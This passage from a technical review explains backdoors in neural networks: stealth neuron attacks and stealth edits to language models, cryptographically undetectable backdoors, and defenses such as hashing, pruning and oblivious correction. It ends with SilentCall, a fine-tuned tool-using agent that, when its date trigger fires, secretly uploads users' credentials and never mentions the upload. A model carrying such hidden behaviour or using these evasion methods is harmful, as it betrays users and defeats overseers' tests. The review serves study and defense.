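An empty bound means that the attacker has no guarantee of success, but the attack may still go undetected. The calculation adds up the chances for the separate items as if each ruled out its own set of directions. Validation inputs tend to resemble one another, so their caps overlap and rule out fewer directions than the sum suggests.

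### Triggers that miss their mark

A real input rarely has a key at exactly the point the attacker chose. Let α be the size of the miss, as a fraction of the trigger's intended distance from the center. Tyukin and colleagues calculated two lower bounds on the probability of going unnoticed, for n = 200, M = 2,500, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3:

| Size of the miss (α) | Any validation set | Randomly drawn validation set |
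|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | none | 0.886 |
| 0.15 | none | 0.533 |
| 0.20 | none | 0.148 |
| 0.30 | none | 0.0004 |

The first bound has to allow for the worst possible validation set, so it guarantees almost nothing to an attacker who misses by 5% and nothing to one who misses by 10%. The second bound assumes that the validation keys scatter at random, with no small region holding more than 100 times the share it would get if they were spread evenly. It tolerates much larger misses, because a random set is unlikely to have items in the few places where they would expose the attack. A validation set that looks large enough by the first bound can therefore be far too small, an effect that Tyukin and colleagues call "concentrational collapse".

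The second bound also covers triggers that differ from an ordinary input in only a few ways. When the attacker can move the key in just 5 of the 200 dimensions, it gives a probability of at least 0.67 for a miss of 1% and 0.33 for a miss of 30%. The first bound gives no useful guarantee in any of these cases.

It is uncertain how closely real validation keys meet the scattering assumption. In one of the networks that Tyukin and colleagues attacked, only about 9 of a key's 128 entries were nonzero on average, far from an even spread. The experiments are therefore a better guide to real networks than either bound.

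### Attacks on image classifiers

Tyukin and colleagues attacked networks trained on two standard image sets, CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They added a neuron or replaced an existing one, making 20 attempts in each setting. In the reduced-dimension runs on MNIST, they let the trigger's key vary in fewer directions.

| Images | Dimensions available | Trigger distance (δ) | Added neuron | Replaced neuron |
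|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 9 | 1/2 | 13 of 20 | no count given |
| MNIST | 109–128 | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| MNIST, reduced | 32–39 | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| MNIST, reduced | 30–39 | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

On CIFAR-10, an attempt failed if any of 1,000 validation images activated the new neuron at all. Thirteen attacks went unnoticed, even though the simple bound guarantees nothing against 1,000 images. With nine dimensions and the settings used, it only limits each image's chance of exposing the attack to about 12%.

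The gap is even clearer on MNIST. The misses there ranged from 0.18 to 0.44, far beyond the point where the first bound stops guaranteeing anything, yet every attack with an added neuron worked. For the first of the 20 attacks, the bound already guarantees nothing at seven validation images, and the owner's set had 2,475.

In the reduced-dimension runs, success halved, then recovered completely when the attacker moved the trigger twice as far out. The formula explains the recovery: for n = 35 and an exact trigger, the chance that one image exposes the attack is at most 4.6% at the shorter distance and 0.006% at the longer one. The attacker can therefore compensate for having fewer dimensions by moving the trigger farther out, as long as real inputs exist at that distance.

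The triggers on CIFAR-10 looked almost the same as ordinary photographs, while those on MNIST were visibly distorted. The original network still gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as the digit or picture they came from. This distinguishes them from adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted until an unaltered model misclassifies them.

Replacing a neuron works because large networks have redundant neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, Tyukin and colleagues could delete any one of 85 of the 128 neurons in a layer without changing any answers on the validation set. Deleting one of the other 43 changed fewer than 3% of the answers.

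These networks are small by current standards, and 20 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Tyukin and colleagues also treated pixels as real numbers, although stored images usually use integers. They did not study how numerical precision affects the attack.

### Stealth edits to language models

An attacker can adjust a photograph in tiny steps until its key reaches a chosen point, but this doesn't work for text, because there are no tiny steps between one sentence and another. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, instead start from a prompt and take whatever key it produces. They then replace one neuron in one block of the model with one that responds to that key and almost nothing else, and whose response makes the model write a chosen answer. They tested this on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture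 from the other two. The method needs no retraining and no access to the training data.

An accidental activation happens when some other prompt has a key close to the trigger's. How often this happens depends on how much the keys of real prompts bunch together, which Sutton and colleagues measure with a quantity called intrinsic dimension. Draw two prompts at random and let x and y be their keys. For a threshold t, the intrinsic dimension is

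n = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ t),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The definition gives n = d at t = 0 for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. Language models rescale their keys, and Sutton and colleagues convert them to vectors of length 1, so the condition amounts to x and y lying within a certain angle of each other. At the setting used in the experiments, the angle is about 11.5 degrees. If one pair of prompts in 2²¹ (about two million) has keys that close, the intrinsic dimension is 20.

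The bound on accidental activation takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose a random prompt activates the neuron with probability P. Two independent prompts then both activate it with probability P². When they do, both keys lie within about 5.7 degrees of the trigger's key, and so within 11.5 degrees of each other. A random pair is that close with probability 2^(−(1+n)). P² can't be larger than this, so

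P ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2).

For n = 20 the bound is about 1 in 1,450, and for n = 40 it is about 1 in 1.5 million. Sutton and colleagues report lower values of n for one layer of GPT-J. In an extra block that they designed for editing, n was 16.7, which gives a bound of about 1 in 460. In the space used by GRACE, an older editing method, n was 13.9, which gives a bound of about 1 in 175. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, so a model's width is a poor guide to its intrinsic dimension.

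Actual activations were rarer than the bound allows. When GPT-J's extra block held 10,000 corrections at once, none of the Wikipedia prompts activated any of them, and only 0.02% of 10,877 other prompts from the dataset that supplied the corrections did. Sutton and colleagues also built 1,000 single-neuron edits for each model and tested them on varied web and book text. None activated in Llama 3 8B or GPT-J, and the average activation rate in Mamba was below 0.02%. Edits in Mamba's early layers were less selective, as expected from the bound, because the intrinsic dimension is lower there.

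Standard benchmarks barely changed. Sutton and colleagues compared the original GPT-J with a version that had one neuron set to zero and with three edited versions:

| Test | Original | One neuron removed | Each of three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word on varied text | 18.5724 | 18.5724 | 18.5724 |
| Science questions (small ARC) | 48.90% | 48.44% | 48.44% |
| School math (small GSM8K) | 3.01% | 3.01% | 3.01% |
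| Sentence completion (small HellaSwag) | 67.91% | 67.91% | 67.91% |
| Pronoun resolution (small WinoGrande) | 64.67% | 64.67% | 64.67% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 12.56% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is the most informative row here because GPT-J is a weak model whose scores on school math and MMLU-Pro were already too low to fall much. The small changes came from removing the old neuron, since removing it without adding an edit had the same effect.

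ROME, the single-fact editor that came before MEMIT, disturbs the model more than a stealth edit does. After one ROME edit, GPT-J's perplexity on text it had written before the edit rose by 6.8%, compared with 0.08% after a stealth edit. ROME slightly changes the output for almost every key, while a stealth edit has no effect until its neuron responds.

Because a stealth edit is meant to change the answer to one prompt only, a user who words the question differently may well get the old mistake. Sutton and colleagues did not measure whether their corrections carry over to paraphrases. AlphaEdit's corrections carried over to most paraphrases but also damaged neighboring facts.

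### One bound for corrections and attacks

A developer may find that a certified model gives a wrong answer to one known prompt. Retraining would be expensive and might introduce new faults, so the developer replaces one neuron instead. The bound limits how often this correction affects other prompts. If n = 40, a random prompt activates the new neuron at most once in 1.5 million times, so the developer can reasonably argue that the model otherwise behaves as it did when it was certified.

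If an attacker makes the change and the new answer is harmful, the same calculation gives the chance that a random test prompt will expose the attack. The theorem does not depend on whether the new answer is true or whether the person who made the change disclosed it. Sutton and colleagues write that "higher editability also implies higher vulnerability to stealth attacks." Rerunning the certification tests would probably give a clean result in both cases.

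A second theorem covers a case closer to that of a secret validation set, in which the test prompt is fixed and the attacker draws the trigger at random, for instance by adding typos to a familiar prompt or putting an unrelated sentence before it. The same bound applies, with n now measuring the spread of the possible triggers. A suite of 1,000 fixed prompts would therefore expose the attack with a probability of at most 69% if n = 20, and at most 0.07% if n = 40. The attacker can estimate n before choosing how to draw the trigger, but the owner can't, because they don't know what kind of trigger to expect.

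Model owners can also use hidden behavior. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, change a few weights in an image model to embed a secret response that identifies its owner, or to make the model unusable unless a small patch appears in the corner of each image. They too prove limits on false activations. An evaluator who found such a response would still have to work out who put it there and why.

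*Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing language models, argues that malicious actors will find editing methods attractive because they take little compute, are widely available and are hard to notice. Stealth edits fit this description well. An employee, a piece of malware or someone who redistributes the model could make one, and the owner might mistake the resulting bad answer for an ordinary error.

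### Defenses and their costs

A theorem showing that a weakness is unavoidable can also help a defender. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) points out that such a theorem stops applying when any of its assumptions fails, so a defender could try to make one of them fail. Tyukin and colleagues propose several defenses of this kind.

One defense is to make layers narrower, and the network deeper to compensate, which leaves the attacker fewer dimensions. On MNIST, fewer dimensions halved the success rate until the attacker moved the trigger farther out. In principle the attacker can always do this, because for any fixed number of dimensions the bound approaches certainty as s approaches 1, provided the trigger is exact. However, a narrow layer forces the attacker to use larger weights for the same guarantee, and an inspector might be able to look for those.

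Narrow layers also have less redundancy. Removing the most expendable neuron left every validation answer unchanged more than 90% of the time in networks with 400 neurons in the attacked layer, but only a little over 60% of the time in networks with 10. Validation is therefore more likely to reveal a replaced neuron in a narrow layer, but narrow networks also lost more accuracy when removing a neuron did change their answers. In a language model, lowering the intrinsic dimension would make attacks easier to expose by accident, but it would also make legitimate corrections interfere with more prompts.

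Another proposal is to make precise triggers harder to find by hiding or randomizing the gradients that guide the search. Tyukin and colleagues concede that this may only slow an attacker down. Their attacks on MNIST worked even with quite imprecise triggers, which is a reason to doubt the defense. It would also do little against stealth edits to language models, because those use whatever key the trigger produces, without searching for a better one.

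Pruning removes weights and neurons that contribute little, including the spare neurons that an attacker could replace. It may also destroy a change that someone has already made. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) studied fingerprints, which are hidden responses that owners edit into language models to identify them later. After 40% pruning of a Qwen model, one kind of fingerprint worked only 7.6% of the time. Other kinds were more robust, and an attacker could aim for the same robustness. Pruning this much also produces a different model, which the owner would have to evaluate again.

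Inspecting the weights directly may be more promising. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to infer the answer an edit inserted from the edited weights alone, and then restore the original behavior. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) recovers the subject of an edit from the weight change, which could let a regulator confirm that an update contains only the corrections a developer has declared. The paper also presents a way to camouflage edits against this analysis. Both methods target edits that alter stored facts, and neither paper establishes that its method would find a single replaced neuron. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) reviews this line of work and still lists stealth edits as a dual-use risk. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are also backdoors that nobody can feasibly find by reading the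 weights.

Hashing avoids the search. A hash is a short code computed from the weights, and if it is well designed, any change to the weights almost certainly changes the code. The owner only has to compare the code with a trusted record, regardless of the number of dimensions, the trigger or the size of the validation set. Tyukin and colleagues suggest computing hashes while the model is running, which takes some computing power. Checking the stored file once would take less, but it would miss attacks like those in *ROBBIN* (2026), which flip bits in the computer's memory after the model has loaded. Legitimate corrections also change the hash, so the owner has to record a new one after each correction. A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same as when the hash was recorded, so if a member of the development team replaced the neuron before then, the hash will match despite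 the backdoor.

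## Backdoors that are proved impossible to detect

Hashing doesn't help a customer who gets the model from the person who planted the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to learn how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan. The bank can test the classifier on past applications and inspect every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, neither check will reveal the backdoor.

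These proofs cover every test that anyone could run in a reasonable time, including tests not yet invented, whereas the bound for stealth attacks concerned a validation set of limited size.

### Two distributions over models

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same procedure gives a different model each time. An honest procedure therefore defines a probability distribution over models, and so does a dishonest procedure that plants backdoors. Suppose a referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two distributions, draws a model from it and asks a tester which distribution the model came from. The tester's advantage is the probability of answering "backdoored" when the model comes from the dishonest procedure, minus the probability of that answer when it comes from the honest procedure. The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

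A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only send inputs and read outputs do almost no better than chance at telling the backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when they also have the architecture, the training data and all the weights.

How much computing power the tester has also matters. Computational undetectability covers every test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Statistical undetectability covers every test, however long it takes. The measure for this is the total variation distance between the two distributions,

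½ ∫ |ρ₀ − ρ₁|,

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are their densities. It equals the largest advantage that any test can have.

For example, suppose an honest trainer generates a million random bits by tossing a fair coin. If a dishonest trainer does the same but makes one of the tosses with a coin that has a 51% chance of heads, the distance is 0.01, and no test can have a larger advantage. Now suppose the dishonest trainer tosses a fair coin only 256 times and expands the results to a million bits with a good pseudorandom generator. The generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the distance is almost 1. This change is not statistically undetectable, since a tester with unlimited time could try every seed, but it is computationally undetectable, since no known efficient test does better than guessing.

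Running an evaluation suite and comparing the score with a pass mark is also a test. If honestly trained models pass 95% of the time and no test has an advantage above 0.01, backdoored models must pass at least 94% of the time. This holds for any pass mark and any suite that the tester has time to run. The guarantee covers only the model, so the bank might still notice something odd about the applications.

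### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction uses digital signatures. A sender computes a signature from a message and a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Forging a signature without the signing key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones.

The company adds a small verification circuit that runs alongside the classifier. The circuit treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of certain numbers, as a possible signature. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier's answer stands. To get a loan approved, the company signs the application and writes the signature into those digits, and the circuit then overrides the classifier.

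The two models can disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find one, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which no efficient tester can do. This is true even of adaptive searches, which can provide much more evidence about ordinary faults than random prompts. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. It is also non-replicable, meaning that customers who have bought triggers cannot use them to make new ones.

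Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the verification circuit is explicit in the weights and easy to find. A tester who can read the weights can therefore tell that there is a backdoor, but still can't trigger it, because the verification key can't be used to create signatures.

Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss, which means gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. The rewrite adds one layer and increases the network's size by at most a constant factor. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that it wasn't learning, which would be suspicious.

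### Tampering with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simpler kind of model, called Random Fourier Features. It classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The vectors gᵢ are random draws from a Gaussian distribution, and training sets only the weights wᵢ.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is close to a half-integer, such as 2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, plus some whole turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. A feature that was cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 2.6) = −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classification flips. This works for any values of wᵢ, so the trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and tamper only with the random numbers.

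Along the secret direction, the vectors gᵢ bunch into evenly spaced layers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In other directions, the vectors look like ordinary Gaussian vectors. An efficient test for the layers would give an efficient way to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on that problem being hard.

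Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Its random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction with only a few nonzero entries. Detecting this extra variation is an instance of the sparse PCA problem. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

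Both white-box results apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay random. Developers usually train every layer of a deep network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive such training. The key to the cosine version is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the company adds the trigger can subtract one from the other to get s, and then use it on any input.

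In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with ordinary Python libraries, showing that planting the backdoor takes no special tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models in weights or outputs. Their work adds little to the case that the backdoor is undetectable, because that case rests on the lattice argument, which they did not try to reproduce.

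A backdoor can also be undetectable and still give its owner no real advantage. In the cosine construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently produce adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

### Planting a collision in a deep network

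Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem, from July 2026, covers deep networks and describes a backdoor that gives the owner an advantage outsiders provably lack. The owner has a secret vector z that can be added to any input x, changing the input greatly while leaving the model's output nearly identical. Backdoor triggers usually do the reverse, causing a large change in the output with a small change to the input.

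Suppose a website converts each uploaded image to a vector and blocks the image if its vector is close to that of a banned image. The owner of the backdoor could make a different image that the website blocks as if it were the banned one. But the owner can't choose the output, which stays close to what the model already gave for x. The theorem does not provide a way to make a language model write a chosen text or obey a harmful request.

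The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, which has n entries, by an m × n matrix A of Gaussian random numbers. Training leaves A unchanged, and m is much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers do not shrink or stretch distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The distance condition excludes many ordinary classifiers, because a layer that reduces a long vector to ten class scores has to map some distant vectors to the same point.

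To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks z at random, with every entry +1 or −1, then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose product with z is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the later layers receive nearly the same vector for x and x + z.

This is hard to detect because honest matrices have such vectors too. For a given z, the chance that all m products are smaller than κ√n is roughly κᵐ. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of z, so an honest matrix has about 2ⁿκᵐ solutions on average, which is at least one when κ is 2^(−n/m) or more. The dishonest trainer knows one solution because they planted it. Planting a solution favors matrices with more solutions, but the number of solutions varies little between matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is Õ(√(m/n)),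 where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

Although solutions exist, the best known efficient algorithm only gets κ down to about √(m/n). If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm gets anywhere near the owner's 2^(−n/m). Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as the smallest output difference an outsider can efficiently achieve, divided by the largest difference between the owner's colliding pairs. They prove that it is at least about

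2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

For n = 10,000 and m = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the strength is about 10²⁷/β and the distance is about 0.1. The distance shrinks much more slowly than the strength grows, and it is not negligible by cryptographic standards. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that gets close to the limit by summing the squares of all the entries in A. Restricting the rows lowers the expected sum by almost one unit per row, from 1,000,000 to about 999,900. The standard deviation is about 1,400, so a tester would correctly guess whether the rows were restricted only about 51.4% of the time. But the theorem covers a single model. With 2,000 independently trained models from the same company, the average sum would be about three standard errors too low.

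Only the strength depends on a cryptographic assumption. If someone found a fast way to solve lattice problems, the backdoor would be no easier to detect, but outsiders might also be able to find collisions, even in honest models.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tried the backdoor on a network that converts small images of clothing to vectors. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so n/m is about 3 and the theorem guarantees very little. The colliding pairs could be orders of magnitude closer together than other pairs of images of the same kind of clothing, but Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the total variation distance.

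In a test of a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted vector gave outputs of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03 to 0.13, depending on m. This roughly billionfold advantage is larger than the theorem provides, because the researchers planted a vector so good that honest and backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close. They think there may still be no efficient test that can tell the matrices apart, but this is unproven.

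### Language models and pre-trained classifiers

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide a signature-based backdoor from people who can read the weights. The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several programs with the same behavior it came from. The trainer converts the network to a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back to a network. The backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable if one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist.

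The proof also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets or training data. It doesn't cover a model released in the normal way, and a customer who receives an obfuscated one at least knows that inspecting it is hopeless. Text has no insignificant digits to alter, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. These results are theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use.

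Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to practice by starting with a pre-trained image classifier. They change some of the weights in its last layers by adding a signal along a secret direction with few nonzero entries, then covering it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing this model from one with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. The proof shows that a tester's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast.

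Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison uses a noisy copy instead of the original model. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noise barely changes the classifier's predictions, so a detector that flags the noisy copy is flagging a clean model. This answer seems right for a customer who has only the finished model. Someone who also has the original checkpoint can see that the weights have changed, whatever the reason.

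Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three image sets, with ten runs for each combination:

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
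| | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, but an evaluator who knew what accuracy to expect could probably have picked out many of the backdoored ConvNet and ResNet-18 models with an ordinary test set. In the table, the backdoor lowered these models' accuracy by 6 to 9 points, while the noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2 points. The Vision Transformers lost much less accuracy and would be harder to catch this way. These results don't contradict the proof, which concerns ever wider layers, but they do mean that the proof is a poor guide to networks of this size.

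Eggen and colleagues strengthen a network's weights along a direction it has already learned, the one that separates two classes. On images of blood cells, their trigger made a ResNet18 mistake one cell type for another 96% of the time, compared with 19% before they changed the weights, and overall accuracy stayed at 98%. But some triggers worked almost as well without the backdoor. One made a Vision Transformer mistake cars for trucks 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it. Pruning, clipping and adding noise to the weights weakened some of the backdoors but didn't reliably remove them. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the change is undetectable in practice but acknowledge that they have no proof.

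All these constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only label poisoned training examples cannot get the same protection from detection. If training on the attacker's examples teaches a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too.

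In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, an easily learned secret rule became easier to reconstruct as the attack became more successful. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the first one. The theorem also doesn't help the bank, whose supplier controls the weights.

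### Proving who trained a model

The trainer can also use a secret that only they could know to prove that they trained the model. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can check it, without access to the weights, by querying the model on z and on an input of all zeros. If the two outputs are almost identical, the person who supplied z very probably trained the model, because nobody else could have found such a vector efficiently.

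Revealing z makes it available to everyone, so the proof works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof instead, which would let the trainer prove knowledge of z without disclosing it. In either case, z is a working backdoor, so a trainer who can claim the model this way can also produce collisions in it.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes three uses for the signature circuit. As a watermark, it makes the model give wrong answers, agreed in advance, to signed images, which an auditor can check. It can also withhold correct predictions from users who have no valid signature. If each customer has their own signature and test images, the owner can work out who leaked a copy. Fine-tuning does not erase the watermark, because the circuit is separate from the network's trained weights. But the guarantees hold only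 against people without access to the weights, and the watermark is lost if someone trains a new model on the old one's answers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, it may be possible to make it harmless. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues discussed two ways to do this. One is to have the company prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. Since tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough to plant a backdoor, the client would have to supply those numbers, get proof that they were fair, or have them generated jointly by several servers, at least one of which is honest. Proving that the training was done as agreed takes far more work than training alone. This approach also doesn't suit a client who is paying for expertise and therefore can't specify the algorithm in advance.

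The other way is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers. Small changes to the input, including triggers that rely on them, then have little effect. But a company that knows how much noise will be added can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which doesn't require checking for germs first. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. P might always get 37 + 85 wrong, so the user avoids asking for that sum directly. Instead, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks P for 37 + 60 and 85 − 60. The answers should be 97 and 25. The user then asks P for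 97 + 25, which should give 22, the correct answer to 37 + 85. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea works for a model if the true answers follow a suitable rule. If the rule is linear, the defender can work out the answer for one input from the answers for others. The defender picks random inputs that each look ordinary, queries the model on them and combines the results. An accurate model must be right on most ordinary inputs, so the attacker can't corrupt enough of them to make the combined result unreliable. Noise averaging lacks this protection because it only queries points near the suspicious input, and an attacker can corrupt all of those without noticeably reducing accuracy.

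Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. They also show how to build an entire clean model when the answers are close to a type of yes-or-no function that includes shallow decision trees. The defender needs only black-box access to the model and assumes nothing about it except its accuracy, which they can check. The corrected answers are accurate on average and are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

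But the defender has to know what kind of rule the true answers follow. That may be realistic for some numerical predictions. An equivalent is hard to see for a language model, where the right response to an open-ended request isn't a simple, known function of its words. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could work on real systems.

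## SilentCall: a backdoored tool-using model that passed its benchmarks

The backdoors in the previous section were built to survive an inspection of every weight. Many customers check much less and choose a model by its benchmark scores. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning, without cryptography, is enough to hide a backdoor from these customers.

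### The hidden call

The models in this experiment are agents that issue tool calls, which are commands that software then runs on the user's machine. Pallakonda and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open-weight models (anyone can download them) with about 4 and 8 billion weights, and made three backdoored versions of each. These do the programming work the user asks for as long as the system message, the text that sets up a conversation, gives a date before 2026. When the date is in 2026, they also issue a second command, which uploads the user's credentials to an outside storage address. (The address doesn't exist, so the experiment leaked nothing.)

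For comparison, Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a benign control of each size on the same conversations without the malicious part. They then gave every model 1,000 requests with an earlier date and the same requests with a 2026 date:

| Model | Version | Correct tool call, earlier date | Hidden call, earlier date | Hidden call, 2026 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
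| | benign control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | backdoored | 88.0–88.7% | 0–0.3% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | benign control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | backdoored | 89.0–89.7% | 0.3–0.6% | 99.7–99.9% |

In these runs, the backdoored models never mentioned the upload in their replies. The original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same call and its result. The hidden call also accompanied the correct one in 95–97% of cases, so a user who read the reply and checked that the task was done would have noticed nothing.

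### The benchmark scores

Pallakonda and colleagues ran all the models on 18 benchmarks. This table gives the average and ten of the individual scores, using the simplest of the three backdoored versions:

| Benchmark | 4B original | 4B benign | 4B backdoored | 8B original | 8B benign | 8B backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 69.7 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
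| GPQA (graduate science) | 16.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 91.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 92.9 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 65.6 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.3 | 11.1 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| GTA (tool use) | 58.5 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use in conversation) | 7.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
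| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 87.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest (appropriate refusals) | 77.7 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |

The average scores don't reveal the backdoor. Compared with the benign control, the backdoored model scored 0.6 points higher at the smaller size and 0.6 points lower at the larger one. The smaller backdoored model scored almost 7 points below the original, but the benign control dropped slightly more, so fine-tuning alone can account for the drop.

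Some individual scores differ by much more than the averages. On HellaSwag, for example, every backdoored version scored about 5 points below the control at the larger size and about 10 points below it at the smaller size. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain gaps this large. Pallakonda and colleagues' claim that the attack "leaves no trace on standard benchmarks" is a little stronger than their data support.

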